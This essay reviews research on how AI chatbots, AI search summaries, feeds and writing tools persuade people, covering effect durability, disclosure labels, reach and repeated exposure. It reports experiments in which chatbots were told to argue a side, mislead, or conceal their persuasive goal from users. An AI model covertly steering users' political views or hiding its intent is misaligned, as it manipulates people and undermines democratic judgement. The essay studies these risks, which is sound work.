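*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared how long the effects of a conversation and a one-way message lasted. Some Americans talked to a chatbot about college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported lower fees for them. After five weeks, 57 per cent of the chatbot's effect and 56 per cent of the video's remained, as measured by an index of three questions. So a one-way message can also have a lasting effect, but the researchers had told viewers to pay careful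 attention. The effect of a half-read summary might fade much faster.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that were still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up, too few to estimate reliably how much of the effect had faded.

### Getting the conversation started

Chen and colleagues based their analysis on Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. In two experiments with 10,417 participants in total, a chatbot was about as persuasive as the teacher's video and as real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a later test of seven models on two issues, found that chatbots are now more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Both results are for people who had already received the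 message.

Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with their chatbot, to see how many people would accept. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. The 2025 participants kept talking when they were free to leave, so the main obstacle seems to be getting people to begin. The 2026 team likewise call their 14-minute conversations "demanding to reproduce outside a paid-survey context".

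Chen and colleagues still estimate that a chatbot would be cheaper than advertising, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter compared with $100 for a video advertisement. This comparison depends almost entirely on how much of the advertisement's effect in the experiment they assume would remain in real life. They asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14 per cent, but used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, and applied no reduction to the chatbot. With the median figure, an advertisement that costs 5 cents to show would move support by 0.7 percentage points, or about $7 per persuaded voter, making it much cheaper than the chatbot.

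The 0.9 per cent figure applies to a campaign that has to invite strangers to talk, and is of little use for judging a company that already runs a popular chatbot. If that company slanted the chatbot's answers on a subject, it would reach everyone who asked about it, though those people would still have chosen to ask.

### What a label tells readers

In August 2026 a European Union rule took effect that requires the providers of chatbots to tell users they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested in the preceding week whether such a notice weakens persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and randomly varied what people learned about it:

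- People who saw no disclosure moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position.
- People who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1 points.
- People who saw the label and the chatbot's instructions moved 6.3 points.

The instructions included the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

The plain label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. At least 98 per cent of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30 per cent of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions did tell people something new. People who read them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave sooner. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. The order to conceal the goal may have accounted for much of the effect, since it makes the campaign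 look dishonest. Disclosing more innocent instructions might reduce a chatbot's influence less.

A search summary's label, such as "AI Overview", is a plain notice that AI wrote the text. Readers may learn more from it than they would from the same notice in a chatbot, because some people can't say whether they have seen an AI summary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that their results don't settle whether labels help in feeds, where users may not know who or what made a post. The same caution seems right for search. But readers can't tell from the label which side a summary favours or what it leaves out. Earlier research that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

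Disclosing the instructions would help only if the slant came from them. A summary might instead lean one way because of the model's training or the pages it drew on. An honest notice would then say that Google had asked for a helpful and neutral overview, which could make readers less careful. A notice that several of the links below disagree with the summary would tell readers something they couldn't guess, but none of these experiments tested one.

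### The four channels and their experiments

The table compares each channel in daily life with the experiments on it. In each cell, daily life comes before the slash and the experiments after it.

| | Chatbot | AI search summary | Feed | Writing suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact | User / researcher | Search engine, after the user's query / researcher, who often picks the query too | Platform, once the user opens the app / same | Software, when the writer pauses / same |
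| Chance of exposure | Low if a campaign has to invite people / certain | High over a month, low for any one subject / certain on mock pages | High for users / same | High while the tool is on / nearly certain |
| Time spent | Varies / 9 to 14 minutes | Seconds / about a minute and a half on the page | Varies / ordinary scrolling | Seconds at a time / about two minutes in total |
| Competing content | Anything read elsewhere / none in the chat | Links and advertisements / usually links or reviews | Other posts / same | Writer's own ideas / same |
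| Persuasive intent | Usually none / explicit instruction | Usually none / usually an instruction to take a side or mislead | That of the people who post / same | Usually none / explicit instruction |
| Repetition | Frequent for some users / usually once | Frequent, on changing subjects / usually once | Daily / ten days to three months | Frequent / once |
| Delay before measurement | Hours to months before it matters / minutes, sometimes months | Hours to months / minutes | Hours to months / a day or less in some cases | Hours to months / minutes |

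The claim that laboratory results apply better to unchosen channels than to chosen ones is strongest on the question of who starts the contact. People who argue about immigration with a chatbot at home have chosen to, whereas in an experiment the researcher makes that choice. A mock results page is closer to real search, because neither participants nor real searchers ask for the summary, but the match is weaker for subjects that few people look up. Even in early 2025, most American adults came across a search summary over the course of a month, but far fewer would have seen one about a given ballot measure. The feed experiments need the least adjustment because their participants used the real product.

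The claim is much weaker for time. The median summary in Pew's 2025 data takes less than 20 seconds to read, about a fortieth as long as the median political conversation in the 2026 experiments. The effect needn't shrink in proportion, because a 200-word message takes about a minute to read and had two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. Short texts can also contain many claims. The AI Overviews in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's audit averaged about 13, roughly as many as the slowed-down AI made in a conversation, though the two teams may have counted differently. The greater difficulty is that participants read the 200-word message as part of a study about it, while a searcher may read one sentence of a summary and move on.

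Searchers also see other views alongside a summary, whereas nobody argued the other side in the chatbot experiments. The raw-milk summaries still had an effect when they appeared beside results that contradicted them. Real links could weaken a summary's effect more if they come from a source the reader trusts, or less if the reader never gets to them. When someone is writing, an assistant's suggestions compete with whatever the writer was about to say, so people with few ideas on a subject may be the most easily influenced.

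Most deployed summaries also differ from the experimental ones in that nobody appears to have asked for a slant. In the raw-milk experiment, Xu and colleagues told the model to open with the benefits and then list them under four subheadings. Google's summaries may favor one side, but a slant that nobody requested should usually be weaker.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much this matters. The experiment, described earlier, compared AI and Wikipedia summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. GPT-4o's ordinary summaries moved opinions on related questions in a liberal direction by 0.14 standard deviations. Summaries that the researchers deliberately gave a liberal framing moved them by 0.28.

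Removing the instruction therefore halved the effect. That ratio is uncertain because it comes from two events and one model, and the effect of the ordinary summaries was too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The comparison is also with Wikipedia's articles, so if those lean one way, the 0.14 is the difference between two slants. Still, the result shows that a summary can persuade even when nobody intends it to.

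The same reduction applies to ordinary chatbot use, because a chatbot that someone asks about a tax plan at home usually hasn't been instructed to change her mind. The difference in intent is therefore a reason to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory for both channels, and it doesn't favour either one.

In feeds, the intent to persuade comes from the activists and politicians who write many of the posts, rather than from the ranking model that selects them. That intent was also present in the experiments on X. Commercial writing tools probably differ most from the versions tested in experiments in this respect, because most of their makers say they avoid political content.

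Assigned exposure therefore reproduces fairly well how a summary reaches people, but not how they read it. Halving the 7-point effect of a 200-word message, because no one asked for a slant, and multiplying by a reading rate of 19 to 39 per cent gives an average effect of 0.7 to 1.4 points for each person shown a summary. Contradictory links would probably lower that further. These figures describe opinion immediately after reading, and the mock-page and writing experiments haven't tested how much of the effect would remain on election day.

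### Small effects on many people

An effect of about a point can still matter if enough people are exposed. Ben Tappin, a lead researcher on the 2025 study, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content. Highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones, so the content that reaches more people usually has the larger total effect.

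The table works through an example. It uses these assumptions:

- One adult in 100 has a conversation with a chatbot that is set to persuade, and it moves each of them by 12 points, close to the result in the 2026 experiments.
- An ordinary summary moves each reader by 1 point. The history summaries moved readers by 0.1 on a five-point scale, or 2.5 points out of 100, and the example reduces this because of competing links.
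- Of the people who search for the subject, 60 per cent get a summary, and 40 per cent of those read it.

| Case | Share of adults reached | Effect on each | Average across all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 1% | 12 points | 0.12 points |
| Ordinary summary, half of adults search | 12% | 1 point | 0.12 points |
| Ordinary summary, 1 in 20 adults search | 1.2% | 1 point | 0.012 points |
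| One-sided summary, 1 in 20 adults search | 1.2% | 7 points | 0.084 points |

If half of adults look up the subject, which is plausible for a common health question, the summary has the same total effect as the conversation, even though its effect on each person is a twelfth as large. If only one adult in 20 looks it up, as may happen with an obscure ballot measure, the summary's total effect is a tenth of the conversation's. Deliberately slanting the summary would close most of that gap.

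Tappin's argument therefore supports concern about summaries only on subjects that many people search for. He also compares pieces of digital content with each other. A long argument can be ten or more times as persuasive as a faint slant in a paragraph, and wider reach doesn't necessarily make up for that difference.

Timing could favour the summary. If the conversation took place a month before the vote, about 40 per cent of its effect might remain on election day, reducing the average from 0.12 to about 0.05 points. People often look up a ballot measure shortly before they vote, so the summary's effect has little time to fade.

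The same average shift in opinion can change different numbers of votes. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone above 50 voted yes, both 0.12-point cases would change the votes of about 12 adults in 10,000. But voters may not act on a one-point rise in their support for a measure, whereas a 12-point rise is more likely to affect their vote. In that case the conversation would change more votes.

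### Why repeated exposures don't simply add up

The average in the table is for one summary per person. People see many summaries, but the effects can't simply be added together. A typical Google user in Pew's data saw about 25 summaries a month and, at a 40 per cent reading rate, would read ten. If each moved her by one point, the effects would add up to 120 points in a year, which is more than the full length of the 100-point scale.

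Most of those summaries are about different subjects, and reading one about knees doesn't change anyone's view of a rent cap. Even two summaries on the same subject may lean in opposite directions.

Even when summaries have the same slant on the same subject, their effects don't add up in full, because the earlier ones fade. If someone reads one a month for a year, simple addition at one point each gives 12 points, as much as a persuasive conversation. But if these effects fade as those of the conversations did, about 40 per cent of each is left after one month and 14 per cent after ten. The 11 earlier summaries then contribute between 0.14 and 0.4 points each, and the total is roughly 2.5 to 5.4 points.

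That range still depends on the twelfth summary persuading as well as the first, which it probably doesn't if it repeats the same facts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But a claim the reader already knows gives her no new reason to change her mind.

Repetition can also reduce support for a message's aims. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Repetition made the messages easier to understand and increased support for climate measures among people well disposed towards scientific authority, but it made the messages more tiring to read and reduced support among the others. Adding up exposures would have predicted the wrong direction of change for the second group. Work on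 the "multiple exposure effect" suggests that repetition can also strengthen a shift, so its effect may depend on the audience and the subject.

Few chatbot experiments have tested repetition. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk to the same model about the same subject once a week for four weeks, and asked after each session how much their opinion had changed. The data could show whether people report less change by the fourth week, but not how much of the change the AI caused, because there was no control group without the conversations. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, so those who remained may have been unusually willing to talk to an AI.

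The feed experiments avoid the problem by measuring the combined effect of everything people saw. The effect of 0.12 standard deviations on X already includes seven weeks of repetition, fading and posts that contradicted one another. Multiplying it by the number of seven-week periods someone has spent on X would repeat the mistake.
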